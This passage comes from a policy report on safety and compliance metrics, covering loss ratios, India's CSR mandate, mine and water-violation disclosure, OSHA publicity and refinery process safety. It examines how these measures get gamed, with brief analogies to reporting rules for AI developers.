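The federal government has discussed the problem more than it has acted on it. In its proposed Medicare Advantage rules for 2026, CMS asked for ideas on changing the ratio to address insurers' ownership of medical businesses, according to Becker's *CMS pitches major Medicare Advantage changes*. In February, CMS (2026) sought comments on adjusting the ratio for individual insurance. CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026), which summarizes the rules it adopted that May, lists no change to the ratio.

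Congress has concentrated on disclosure. A bill introduced in June 2026 would make insurers publish how much of each premium dollar goes to claims, quality improvement, and overhead or profit (Ripon Advance, *Pfluger sponsors Premium Transparency Act to detail where health premiums are spent*, 2026). In July, two House committees advanced Medicare Advantage bills that include loss-ratio reporting (Patil and Socker, *The Push for Medicare Advantage Transparency*, 2026). The share spent on claims would not by itself show how much an insurer paid its own doctors or whether it overpaid them.

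A better check would compare the prices that companies in the same group charge each other with those that unrelated companies charge. Brookings recommends that CMS obtain the internal prices through audits and information requests, and points out that the tax authorities already monitor such prices. *Medical loss ratio requirements* (2026), by the actuarial firm Milliman, discusses using customary prices as a benchmark. The drug industry's trade group commissioned the paper, and the industry has an interest in the outcome because several large insurers own businesses that negotiate drug prices.

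### India's 2% rule

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above certain size or profit thresholds, such as a yearly net profit of 50 million rupees, to spend at least 2% of their average net profits on corporate social responsibility or explain why they have not. A committee of each company's board plans the spending. *Beyond disclosure* reports that the law was expected to affect over 3,000 companies and generate about $2 billion in spending, but that it left companies broad discretion over how to use the money.

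Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), in *The impact of mandated corporate social responsibility*, studied how companies responded to the law by using its thresholds, which covered some firms and not others. They also collected detailed spending figures by hand for a group of large firms. Firms that had spent less than 2% increased their spending after the law took effect, while large firms that had spent more than 2% reduced theirs. The paper calls these reductions "presumably unintended".

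A company that gave 4% to improve its reputation may have cut back because customers took less notice once every large company had to give something. Its directors may also have come to see 2% as the proper amount. But some convergence would happen without any law, because a company that gives an unusually large amount one year, perhaps after an earthquake, will usually give less the next. A simple comparison of high and low spenders before and after the law would therefore exaggerate its effect.

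*How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (Tantri, 2023) compares the years before and after the law and reports that the mandate also discouraged voluntary giving, leading companies to reduce their social spending.

The rule's defenders emphasize total social spending. *Why comply with an unenforced policy?* (2020) found that this spending increased significantly even though the government did not monitor companies or punish those that fell short. It attributes the increase to a social norm around the 2% target and to companies' concern for their reputations. If so, a minimum can change behaviour with little enforcement.

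Total spending can rise even if the most generous firms cut back. Suppose five companies with equal profits spend 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2.5% and 4% of their profits on social purposes. After the law, the first four spend 2% and the last spends 2.5%. Total spending rises by 31%, but four of the companies now report the same figure, and an outsider can no longer tell which of them would have given anything voluntarily.

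### What a minimum does to the figure

American insurers' ratios also became more alike. In the individual market, insurers with low ratios averaged 71% before the rule, and the others averaged 87%. By 2013 the rule had reduced that difference by an estimated nine points, and many insurers had ratios close to 80%, a cluster that had not existed before. The share of customers whose insurers were below 80% fell from 52% in 2010 to 30% in 2013.

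The ratio still showed which insurers owed rebates, but it had become less informative about the others. Before the rule, insurers had little reason to aim for a ratio of 80%. Afterwards, an insurer might have reached 80% by cutting its premiums, no longer bargaining with hospitals or overpaying its own doctors. Customers could not tell from the ratio which of these it had done, although only the premium cut would clearly have saved them money.

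A minimum would have a similar effect on Alder and Birch, the imaginary factory owners from the start of the report. Alder spends $10 million on safety and prevents four accidents a year, while Birch spends $6 million and prevents six. If each has revenue of $100 million and a law sets a minimum of 8%, Birch must spend $2 million more. Alder may reduce its spending, as the large Indian firms did. Their original safety shares of 10% and 6% ranked them in the wrong order, but if Alder cuts $2 million, both shares will be 8%.

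Whether the law prevents accidents depends on how Birch uses the extra money, and the same question applies to proposed spending minimums for AI developers. If each dollar Alder spends is as effective as before, its cut leads to 0.8 more accidents a year. Birch's extra $2 million must therefore prevent more than 0.8 accidents a year for the law to reduce the total, so each extra dollar must be more than 40% as effective as those Birch already spends. Birch may well manage this if it improves its inspections. But if it pays a sister company more for the same safety course, the two factories will together have more accidents than before the law, even though both will still report 8%.

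## Violations found by inspectors and published: mines, drinking water and workplaces

A company subject to a spending minimum knows how much it has to report and calculates its own spending. A count of violations is harder to manipulate if a government inspector decides whether the company has broken a rule. American regulators publish violations in mining, workplace safety and drinking water. Inspectors look for violations in mines and workplaces, but water suppliers collect most of the evidence of their own violations.

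### Mine citations in financial reports

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. In response, Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia added Section 1503 to the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's law on financial regulation. The section requires listed companies that own American mines to report safety violations to their investors. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine inspectorate, had been posting mines' violations and injuries on its website since 2000, but Rockefeller complained that companies did not have to publish their safety records.

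MSHA must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. An inspector who finds a violation issues a citation, which may carry a fine, and can order miners out of a dangerous area. Under section 1503, a company's quarterly and annual reports must give its serious citations, proposed fines, mining deaths and legal disputes over safety. The company must report these citations even if they are too minor to matter to investors, though it can leave out environmental costs for that reason. American companies must also announce an imminent danger order within four business days. Inspectors issue these orders when a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone before it can be fixed.

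Nearly all of this information was already public, so researchers could test the effect of having companies repeat it somewhere more prominent. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners had to file these reports with mines whose owners did not. Their working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), gives detailed results for 2002 to 2013. It compares how much each group changed after the law, so differences between the groups that stayed constant over time do not affect the result.

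Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at listed companies' mines, relative to other mines. Inspectors issued about eight citations per 100 hours at listed companies' mines, so the drop is roughly one citation per 100 hours. Injuries fell by 13%, which is about one fewer injury every five years at a mine with 100 full-time workers. Mines report their own injuries, so the injury figure includes only those that killed or permanently disabled someone or kept a worker off work for at least a week, which are harder to hide.

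Public anger after the explosion might have pushed listed companies to improve even without section 1503. To check this, the study looked at how mine owners responded to a 2006 safety law that Congress passed after similar disasters and applied to every mine. Listed and unlisted owners responded in much the same way. The study also found no sign that listed companies had improved their figures by selling their most heavily cited mines to private owners.

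Inspectors had a new reason to be lenient, since investors would see the serious citations. Christensen and colleagues point to earlier research on restaurant grades, which found that inspectors gave more scores just above the cutoff for a better grade once they knew diners would see the grade. If mine inspectors had been downgrading serious violations to minor ones, which companies need not report, minor citations should have risen, but they fell. Serious citations fell somewhat more, so inspectors may have been a little lenient, but the drop in injuries suggests that most of the improvement was real.

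As safety improved, output per hour worked fell by 7.1% at listed companies' coal mines, relative to the others. The study assumes that a miner earns $25 an hour and produces four tons of coal in that time, worth $50 a ton, which makes labour 12.5% of revenue. On those assumptions, the lower output per hour raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. If miners were working more slowly to avoid accidents, this was a safety expense that would not appear in a safety budget.

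### Why repeating public information had an effect

A company's safety record was hard to find on MSHA's website. Someone interested in the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway would have had to know that the Jim Bridger coal mine in Wyoming belonged partly to PacifiCorp, which belonged to an energy company owned by Berkshire. The average company in the study owned about 24 mines, and outsiders had no ready list of them. The website also had few visitors, ranking about 54,500th among American websites in 2015.

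The new reports gathered the citations under the owner's name, in documents that investors, analysts and journalists already read. Share prices suggest that some investors had lacked this information. Before the law, share prices barely moved on average in the five trading days after inspectors issued an imminent danger order. Once companies also had to announce these orders, their shares fell by an average of 0.7%. Among companies that announced several orders, the first announcement lowered share prices by about 2% over two days, and later ones by about 0.55%.

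Mutual funds also reacted, reducing their holdings by 0.7% more in quarters when MSHA posted an order than in other quarters, and by a further 0.9% if the company also announced it. The fund managers may have cared about miners' safety or worried that their customers would see what they owned.

The market evidence is weaker than the evidence on citations and injuries. Several of the price reactions are barely distinguishable from chance, and about three-quarters of the companies never announced an imminent danger order, so the stock market could have influenced them only through the threat of a price drop. The law may also have worked through executives, who have to certify financial reports. They now had to certify reports that listed the citations every quarter, and could no longer plausibly say that they had not known about them.

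### Water suppliers report to their customers

Drinking water has a similar rule, but the readers are customers who cannot take their business elsewhere. Under a 1996 law, every community water supplier must prepare a yearly report on its water that lists any violations and explains their possible health effects. The first reports covered 1998. The required method depends on how many people a supplier serves:

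- Up to 500: provide the report on request.
- 501 to 9,999: publish it, for example in a local newspaper.
- 10,000 or more: mail it to customers.
- 100,000 or more: mail it and post it online.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They found that the disclosure law reduced total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%, at the larger suppliers, which had to mail their reports.

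*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) used records from 46,900 suppliers nationwide. It matched suppliers that had to publish their reports with similar but smaller suppliers that only had to provide them on request. Required publication reduced health-based violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted at least four years. The evidence for an extra benefit from mailing reports or posting them online was less consistent.

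Customers probably did not cause the improvement by buying less water, because suppliers are local monopolies and households drink only a tiny share of the water they buy. If political pressure had been responsible, the effect might have been larger in places with richer or better-educated residents, or with different voting habits, but the study found no such pattern. Baker and colleagues think it more likely that measuring and reporting violations led suppliers to improve their processes, though they had no data on what suppliers changed.

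Since 2013, water suppliers that had to mail these reports have been allowed to post them online and mail customers a notice instead. The Massachusetts environment department's page *EPA 2027 Consumer Confidence Report Rule Revisions* covers further federal changes to the rules.

### How extra samples erase a violation

Water suppliers collect the samples that show whether they have broken the rules. Among other things, laboratories test the samples for total coliforms, a group of bacteria whose presence can mean that contamination has entered the pipes. Until the end of March 2016, federal rules allowed up to 5% of a month's samples to test positive if the supplier took at least 40, and no more than one if it took fewer, according to the text reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2024).

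Suppose that two towns find too many positive samples, and each takes more samples before the month ends. All the new ones are clean.

| Town | Samples | Positive | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small town, before extra samples | 30 | 2 | 1 sample | Violation |
| Small town, after extra samples | 40 | 2 (5%) | 5% | No violation |
| Larger town, before extra samples | 40 | 3 (7.5%) | 5% | Violation |
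| Larger town, after extra samples | 60 | 3 (5%) | 5% | No violation |

The extra samples eliminated both violations but left the bacteria in the water. Neither town falsified anything, and more testing would normally be a sign of care.

*Sampling out* (Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, 2009) examined monthly records from more than 500 Massachusetts water suppliers between 1993 and 2003, and found that some took extra samples strategically to avoid violations. The suppliers most likely to avoid a violation by taking extra samples were also the most likely to take them. If suppliers had taken only the required samples, a significant number of additional violations would have occurred. *Beyond Violations* (Poli, Couleau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the extra sampling was concentrated in months when suppliers had already detected contamination. That timing fits an effort to avoid violations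 better than it fits simple caution, unless the suppliers were only trying to learn how far the contamination had spread.

This makes the earlier Massachusetts result harder to interpret, because the two studies cover the same state and mostly the same years. If suppliers took extra samples just as often before the 1996 law, they hid violations in both periods, and the estimated percentage drop could still be about right. But if they began taking more extra samples to avoid mailing bad news to their customers, part of the drop came from gaming. Nobody has settled the question nationally. The Massachusetts sampling records were on paper and took a year to compile, and Baker and colleagues would have needed the same records for more than 46,000 suppliers.

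In mining, by contrast, a government inspector's citation stays on the record even if the owner inspects the tunnels ten more times and finds nothing wrong.

The EPA removed this incentive when it revised the coliform rule in *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2013). Repeated detections of total coliforms no longer count as a monthly violation, but the supplier has to investigate and correct the problem. The legal limit now applies to *E. coli*, a more reliable sign of faecal contamination, as the State of Oregon's *EPA Revised Total Coliform Rule* explains. But the EPA reduced the gaming partly by giving customers less information. According to The Journalist's Resource, suppliers no longer had to tell the public about some of the contamination found in routine tests.

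Brazil still uses a 5% limit for suppliers serving at least 20,000 people. Poli and colleagues found that about 45% of the Brazilian municipalities that report water data take more samples than the rules require, and that these record fewer violations than those that take exactly the required number. They may have better water, or they may be diluting bad results with extra samples. Some also take extra samples because the law requires them after a positive result. Other municipalities take too few samples to detect problems reliably, and between 5% and 17% report nothing in a given year. Those that report nothing are mostly poorer places, where the water is more likely to be unsafe, but they add no violations to the national figures.

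Testing for lead gives suppliers other ways to influence the result, such as choosing homes where lead is less likely. *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis*, a summary by UMass Amherst, describes a study of lead levels reported from 2011 to 2020. Before 2016, about 3% of medium-sized suppliers reported a level exactly equal to a federal threshold, a share unlikely to arise by chance. A higher level would have meant more testing or expensive repairs. The clustering at that threshold almost disappeared after lead contamination in Flint, Michigan, drew national attention to suppliers' testing. The researchers used a method designed to separate manipulation from ordinary rounding, but they do not allege deliberate fraud.

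Some operators appear to have invented results. In a 1990s audit, *Drinking Water Data Integrity*, the EPA's inspector general reported that operators at about 4% of the surface water systems in one region had submitted invalid or potentially falsified data. EPA guidance at the time recommended on-site surveys as probably the best way to find false results.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

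The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety rules, uses publicity more selectively. In 2009 it began sending local newspapers and trade publications press releases about most employers fined at least $40,000 after an inspection, or $45,000 in some regions. A typical release from that year described $73,275 in fines against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, for faults such as missing guardrails and unsafe wiring. The local paper ran the story the same day.

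In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff to measure how other employers reacted. A workplace with a $39,000 fine is probably much like one with a $41,000 fine, but OSHA was far more likely to publicize the larger fine. OSHA had not made the cutoff public, so employers had no particular reason to bargain their fines down to just below it. By comparing what later happened near workplaces on either side of the cutoff, Johnson could separate the effect of publicity from the effect of having a dangerous workplace nearby.

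An OSHA press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's study. Earlier research had found that an ordinary OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by no more than 48%. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. That number depends on the method of calculation, and Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* gave a conservative estimate of at least 40.

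OSHA can record violations only at workplaces it inspects, so the study also looked at serious accidents. Inspections triggered by a death, or by an accident that put at least three workers in hospital, became less common near publicized workplaces. This makes it unlikely that employers had only become better at satisfying inspectors.

Employers improved only in areas where labour unions were strong, including employers whose own workers did not belong to one. Fear of being the next employer OSHA inspected would not easily explain this, because it should have affected employers everywhere. Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid costly responses from their workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Johnson's 2022 presentation of *Regulation by Shaming* adds that the effect was larger where local newspapers were strong. The same press release might therefore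 achieve little in a town without strong unions or newspapers.

The press releases are much less useful to a worker choosing between employers than this effect suggests. They identify some dangerous workplaces but give no information about the rest. The size of a fine also depends partly on the employer's size and on how many workers a hazard affects, so two workplaces with the same fault can fall on different sides of the cutoff.

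### Inspection effort, changing rules and appeals

A violation enters the record only if someone looks for it. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections, while the rules covered eight million workplaces. At that rate, the average workplace would be inspected about once a century. A workplace with no OSHA violations on record has usually not been inspected, whereas a mine with no citations has passed at least two inspections in the past year.

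Even in mining, the published number of citations depends on how long inspectors spend looking. At a constant rate of eight citations per 100 inspection hours, a mine would receive about 40 citations in 500 hours and 80 in 1,000. Christensen and colleagues therefore divided citations by inspection hours. Section 1503 does not require companies to report those hours, so an investor cannot calculate this rate from the financial report alone.

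Berkshire's annual report for 2014 lists 47 serious citations at its Bridger underground mine and three at its Bridger surface mine. The underground mine may well have been more dangerous, but the law also requires at least twice as many inspections there. A cut in MSHA's budget could lead to fewer inspections and make every mine's record look better without making anyone safer. Inspection rates also vary with disclosure itself. Plants that began reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory received more inspections than other plants, which gave inspectors more chances to find violations.

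Violations that a regulator finds can also be missing from the public database. Baker and colleagues cite a federal audit which estimated that states correctly reported to the EPA only 76% of health-based drinking water violations and about 16% of failures to test the water or report the results.

What counts as a violation depends on the rules. When new bacteria standards took effect at the end of 1990, recorded drinking water violations rose, though the water may not have become worse. In 2016 the revised coliform rule ended one kind of violation. Comparisons over time have to allow for such changes, and Baker and colleagues ended their study at 2001 partly because several standards changed soon afterwards. Counts of exceeded limits also leave out harmful contaminants that have no legal limit.

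Violations can fall without injuries falling, because some rules may have little connection with the accidents that hurt people. The mining study is persuasive largely because citations and serious injuries both fell. If only citations had fallen, owners might have been fixing what inspectors checked and neglecting other hazards.

Companies can also contest citations. At the underground Bridger mine, 19 legal actions began during 2014 and 19 were resolved. Berkshire warns in its report that contests and appeals may reduce or dismiss penalties, but it lists all citations, including contested ones. The published count may therefore include some that are later overturned. Leaving out contested citations would be worse, because an owner could then keep a violation out of its annual report by filing an appeal.

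## Injury rates and rare disasters in the oil industry

The study of mine citations used serious injuries to check whether mines had become safer. Injury counts are useful for tracking hazards that hurt workers every year, but much less useful for hazards that cause no harm for decades and then kill many people at once. An oil refinery has both kinds. A worker may slip on a wet staircase, or a whole unit may explode. The industry calls the prevention of ordinary injuries personal safety, and the prevention of major fires, explosions and toxic releases process safety.

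### The recordable injury rate

OSHA requires employers in hazardous industries to log work injuries that lead to time off, lighter duties, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. Companies use the log to calculate

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked

One hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the number of cases per 100 workers. If the paint factory has 250 workers and four cases, its rate is 1.6.

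The formula gives every case the same weight. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 cases in a year, a rate of 1. An explosion that killed 15 workers would raise the rate to 1.75, and so would 15 cuts that needed stitches. Some versions leave out deaths. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, explains in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that OSHA's rate excluded deaths, while the oil company BP counted a death the same as an injury.

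Employers keep the injury log, and small decisions affect what goes into it. A cut that gets stitches is recordable, but the same cut may not be if the worker makes do with a bandage. At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, the injury rate was the only safety measure in the 2003–2004 bonus plan. A company investigation of a 2004 fire there concluded that the refinery's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes". Employees told consultants that they felt blamed when they got hurt. The refinery's 2005 safety plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk.

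These documents are good evidence that people held back reports, but they do not show how many injuries were missing from the log. Counting them would require an outside record, like the hospital claims that revealed nursing homes' unreported falls. Even a complete log would have provided little information about the refinery's greatest danger.

### Texas City before the explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at the refinery pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. A faulty instrument showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. Liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers and injured 180 other people.

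The July before the explosion, the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 might also be the best ever. The contractors had just returned from a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record when the explosion happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012).

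Accidents at the refinery had killed 23 workers in 30 years, three of them in 2004. BP's leaders considered further intervention but did not act, because the injury rate had improved. OSHA also concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, so it gave less attention to plants at risk of explosion.

Incidents in which a hazardous substance escaped from its pipes or tanks rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If the incidents were independent, this increase was more than six times the difference that chance would typically produce between two years. More thorough reporting could explain part of the increase, but an outsider who saw these counts would have had good reason to ask questions.

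BP followed the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's advice and commissioned a separate review of its five American refineries. The review panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker and usually called the Baker panel, found serious process safety problems at all five (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* quotes the panel's central conclusion that BP had greatly improved its injury rates but "did not emphasize process safety".

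The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists several other plants with the same pattern as Texas City. A Phillips plant had gone several million working hours without an injury that made a worker miss work before explosions killed 23 people there in 1989. Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award based on injury records a few weeks before an explosion killed seven workers there in 2010.

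The list includes only plants that had accidents, so it cannot show that a low injury rate makes a disaster more likely. Many plants with low rates never explode. It does show that a low rate provides little reassurance. This is because gloves and handrails, which prevent many common injuries, do nothing to stop a tower from overflowing.

### What the maintenance budget showed

Spending figures might have been an earlier warning. In 2002 BP asked why the Texas City refinery was in such poor condition, and its analysts traced the problem to a decade of cuts, which began under Amoco and continued after Amoco merged with BP in 1999. Capital spending had fallen by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and total maintenance spending by 41% during the 1990s. After the merger BP told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%. One refinery's manager considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut,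 but Texas City came close to the target, reducing maintenance, inspection staff, training and fire drills, among other things.

BP's leaders asked for another 25% cut for 2005. The refinery's manager objected and got less than half of it restored. The refinery had made over $1 billion in profit the year before, more than any other BP refinery.

Comparing the Texas City refinery's maintenance spending with that of its competitors would have been misleading. Figures from Solomon Associates, a firm that compares refineries, showed that Texas City spent more than others of similar size and complexity. Managers responded by aiming to close the 25% gap. But the higher spending may have reflected the refinery's poor condition.

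The most recent trend was also misleading. Maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003–2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns rather than extra care, as with PG&E's emergency wire replacements. One pipe failure in 2004 caused $30 million in damage.

The useful figure was spending on planned maintenance at this one refinery over many years, separate from emergency repairs. BP's executives had most of that information by late 2002 and still ordered further cuts. Publishing the information would have helped only if someone outside the company, such as a regulator, an insurer or a union, had noticed the decline and been able to make BP respond.

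Investigators differed on how far the cuts were to blame. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and a failure to invest had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. The Baker panel said it had found no evidence that BP intentionally skimped on safety to save money, according to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007). The two findings are compatible, since managers can make a plant more dangerous without meaning to. The panel was also not asked to find the root causes of the explosion. BP accepted that the accident was preventable, but a spokesman said the company did not understand the basis for some of the board's early comments, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*.

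### A good year for Transocean

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. Eleven people died. BP was in charge of the well, and the drilling contractor Transocean supplied the rig and most of the crew. Visiting executives were on board that day, partly to celebrate the rig's low injury rate.

Transocean's injury rate for all of 2010 was 0.74, better than its 2009 goal of a rate below 0.82. At a company with 20,000 full-time workers, 11 deaths add only about 0.06 to the rate, so a small reduction in ordinary injuries can more than offset that increase.

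Safety counted for 20% of Transocean executives' bonuses, and financial results counted for 70%. The safety formula for 2010 produced a payout of 115% of the target. A board committee cut this to 67.4% because of the deaths, but Transocean still described 2010 as its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, the executives donated their safety bonuses to the families of the dead.

BP's yearly safety figures for the Gulf had similar gaps. The report for 2009 gave detailed injury rates. It listed overdue inspections as a measure but gave no number for them, and it left out well kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil, gas or water into a well. If a crew is too slow to notice a kick and seal the well, the kick can become a blowout, an uncontrolled release like the one at Macondo.

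The Macondo well had a serious kick on 8 March, six weeks before the disaster. The crew did not notice it for about 30 minutes, and 35 barrels of fluid entered the well. In 2009, Transocean's crews had caught 84% of their kicks before 20 barrels entered. BP required staff to record such events in its incident system, but nobody recorded this one, and the manager responsible for the well did not know about the requirement. Transocean filed a report, which identified nothing to correct. On 20 April, the day of the disaster, the crew again reacted too late.

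### What ten quiet years can prove

Counting disasters directly avoids the problems of the injury rate, but the counts are nearly always zero. Suppose that a refinery has the same unknown probability *p* of a major explosion every year, and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* years in a row without an explosion is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest value of *p* that a quiet record leaves reasonably open, statisticians can solve

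(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is the 95% upper bound. If the true probability were any higher, a record this quiet would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Years without an explosion | Upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Ten years without an explosion at a refinery are not enough, on their own, to rule out a 26% chance of one every year. The true probability is almost certainly far lower, but we believe that because of what we know about refineries in general. Showing from this refinery's record alone that the annual probability is below 1% would take about 300 years without an explosion.

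Thirty refineries together accumulate 300 years of operation in a decade. If none of them exploded in that time, the average risk would probably be low, but the record would not show which refinery was the most dangerous. Adding up the years also assumes that the plants do not change. If a refinery has been cutting maintenance for ten years, its early years without an explosion are weak evidence that the next year will be safe.

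Precursor events, the smaller failures that can lead to a disaster, provide information much faster than disasters do. Transocean recorded 71 kicks across its fleet in 2009. By the square-root rule, the random variation in a count of that size is about 12%. If the company had drilled just as much the next year and had 97 kicks, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the increase. An outsider would have learned almost nothing from one more year without a blowout.

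A precursor count is still only part of the risk. A simple way to write the relationship is

expected blowouts = kicks × chance that a kick becomes a blowout

If a company has 70 kicks a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a blowout, it can expect 0.07 blowouts a year, or one every 14 years. If its crews become slower to react and that chance triples, it can expect one about every five years, even though the number of kicks has not changed. The size of each kick can help reveal slower reactions, because a large kick suggests that the crew noticed it late. Transocean recorded both the number and size of kicks, and treated size as a measure of crew performance.

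### Four tiers of warning signs

After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the United Steelworkers union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, to develop a standard for measuring process safety. API published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, in April 2010, the same month as the Anacortes explosion and the Macondo blowout. It is voluntary and covers refineries and petrochemical plants. It sorts indicators into four tiers, from the most serious events to the everyday condition of a plant's defences.

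| Tier | What it counts | Example at the paint factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the gravest consequences, such as a death or a large fire | Leaking solvent catches fire and kills a worker |
| 2 | Smaller releases | Solvent leaks onto the floor and hurts nobody |
| 3 | Times when a safety system had to act | A relief valve opens because the pressure in a tank is too high |
| 4 | The condition of equipment, training and management | Twelve of the 200 valve tests are overdue |

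Events in the lower tiers happen more often and give managers a chance to act before anyone gets hurt, but they are harder to compare between companies. Each plant chooses its own limits and inspection schedules, so a plant with strict limits may report more tier 3 events than a careless one. Anyone who defines reportable incidents for AI systems faces the same choice between serious events that are rare and minor ones that are hard to define consistently.

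The evidence that lower-tier events predict higher-tier ones comes mostly from looking back at disasters. At Texas City, the warnings included eight serious releases from the same vent system, hundreds of releases elsewhere and a growing list of unfinished safety work, but investigators searched for these signs after the explosion. A proper test would follow many plants, including those with bad figures and no disaster, to see whether plants with more small failures later had more large ones. Such a test is difficult because definitions differ and any one plant has few tier 1 events.

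The case for using a precursor is stronger when it is a step towards the disaster. A kick can turn into a blowout, so preventing kicks removes opportunities for blowouts. Preventing slips on the stairs does not prevent explosions in the same way. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggests that kicks could serve as a benchmark across the offshore industry, because they happen to many companies around the world. It also advises companies to combine several indicators with other evidence, such as surveys and accident investigations, instead of relying on any single number.

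### Gaming the precursors

A company can game precursor counts at least as easily as injury counts, because a near miss injures no one and often causes no damage. If two rigs each have ten kicks and one reports only five, the rig that reports all ten looks twice as dangerous. PG&E's bonus for low leak counts, described earlier, had a similar effect. At Texas City, three of the eight earlier incidents involving the vent system appeared in no BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents.

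Requiring more reports can also fail. Transocean expected every worker on the Deepwater Horizon to fill in a daily card on safe or unsafe behaviour. Crew members told investigators that the quota produced pointless observations, and that safety meetings focused more on the number of cards than on their content. Some workers were afraid to write critical cards, and one said he had seen people fired over them. The cards also tended to record visible faults, such as missing safety glasses, rather than a hidden defect in the equipment meant to seal the well.

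Tier 4 measures can also mislead, because staff can complete the paperwork without doing the work. Before the Texas City explosion, staff had ticked off critical steps in the startup procedure that nobody had carried out. On the Deepwater Horizon, one of the emergency systems for sealing the well leaked in 2006, 2008 and 2009, and Transocean disabled it each time. The form for each occasion listed a risk assessment as necessary, but none of the three recorded how long the rig would operate without the system. All three would still have counted as successes in a tally of completed forms.

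Even so, tying bonuses to a safety measure can get safety work done. BP's Texas City refinery finished 95% of its process safety tasks on time in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. Its process safety manager said the rate fell after BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. It is therefore safer to tie bonuses to work that someone else can check than to events that employees can choose not to report.

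Industries usually address workers' fear of punishment by making reports confidential. American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA since 1976, and NASA removes their names before it shares the information. The offshore regulator introduced SafeOCS, a similar program for near misses, in 2015. The psychologist James Reason argues that workers report errors when a company protects those who do and punishes only reckless or similarly serious misconduct. Texas City adopted a "Just Culture" policy, named after this idea, in 2004, but its manager combined it with more frequent punishment to create a "culture of discipline".

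Keeping company names confidential in near-miss reports makes honest reporting more likely, but it also means that an investor or a neighbour cannot use the reports to identify the most dangerous operator. The reports can still reveal a common fault in a type of valve. A regulator can publish industry totals and keep the details private, but then it needs some other way to compare companies.

Automatic records avoid part of this dilemma. Texas City's control computers had stored five years of readings from the tower that overflowed. In more than three-quarters of its startups, the liquid had risen above the range the level instrument could measure, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Operators had not reported these events and managers had not reviewed the readings, but investigators could still retrieve them. The readings would have been a valuable early warning if managers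 had reviewed them, although an instrument can also fail, as this one did on the day of the explosion.

### Reporting duties since Macondo

Before the 2010 Gulf blowout, the offshore regulator required companies to report major events such as fires, explosions, collisions and losses of well control. It also asked them to voluntarily report yearly injury figures and the number and volume of oil spills. Companies, trade associations and regulators largely judged offshore safety by injuries and deaths, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012).

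The yearly figures became mandatory in February 2011. In 2016 new federal rules also required offshore companies to report failures of well control equipment, one important kind of precursor. The Center for Offshore Safety, an industry group, began in 2015 to publish its members' combined figures, which included some less serious events such as crane accidents.

The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) reports that the rate of offshore injuries causing lost work time fell considerably over the previous decade. The rate rose slightly in 2020 and 2021 because companies included COVID-19 cases. The overall decline is good for offshore workers, but Transocean's injury rate also improved in the year of the blowout.

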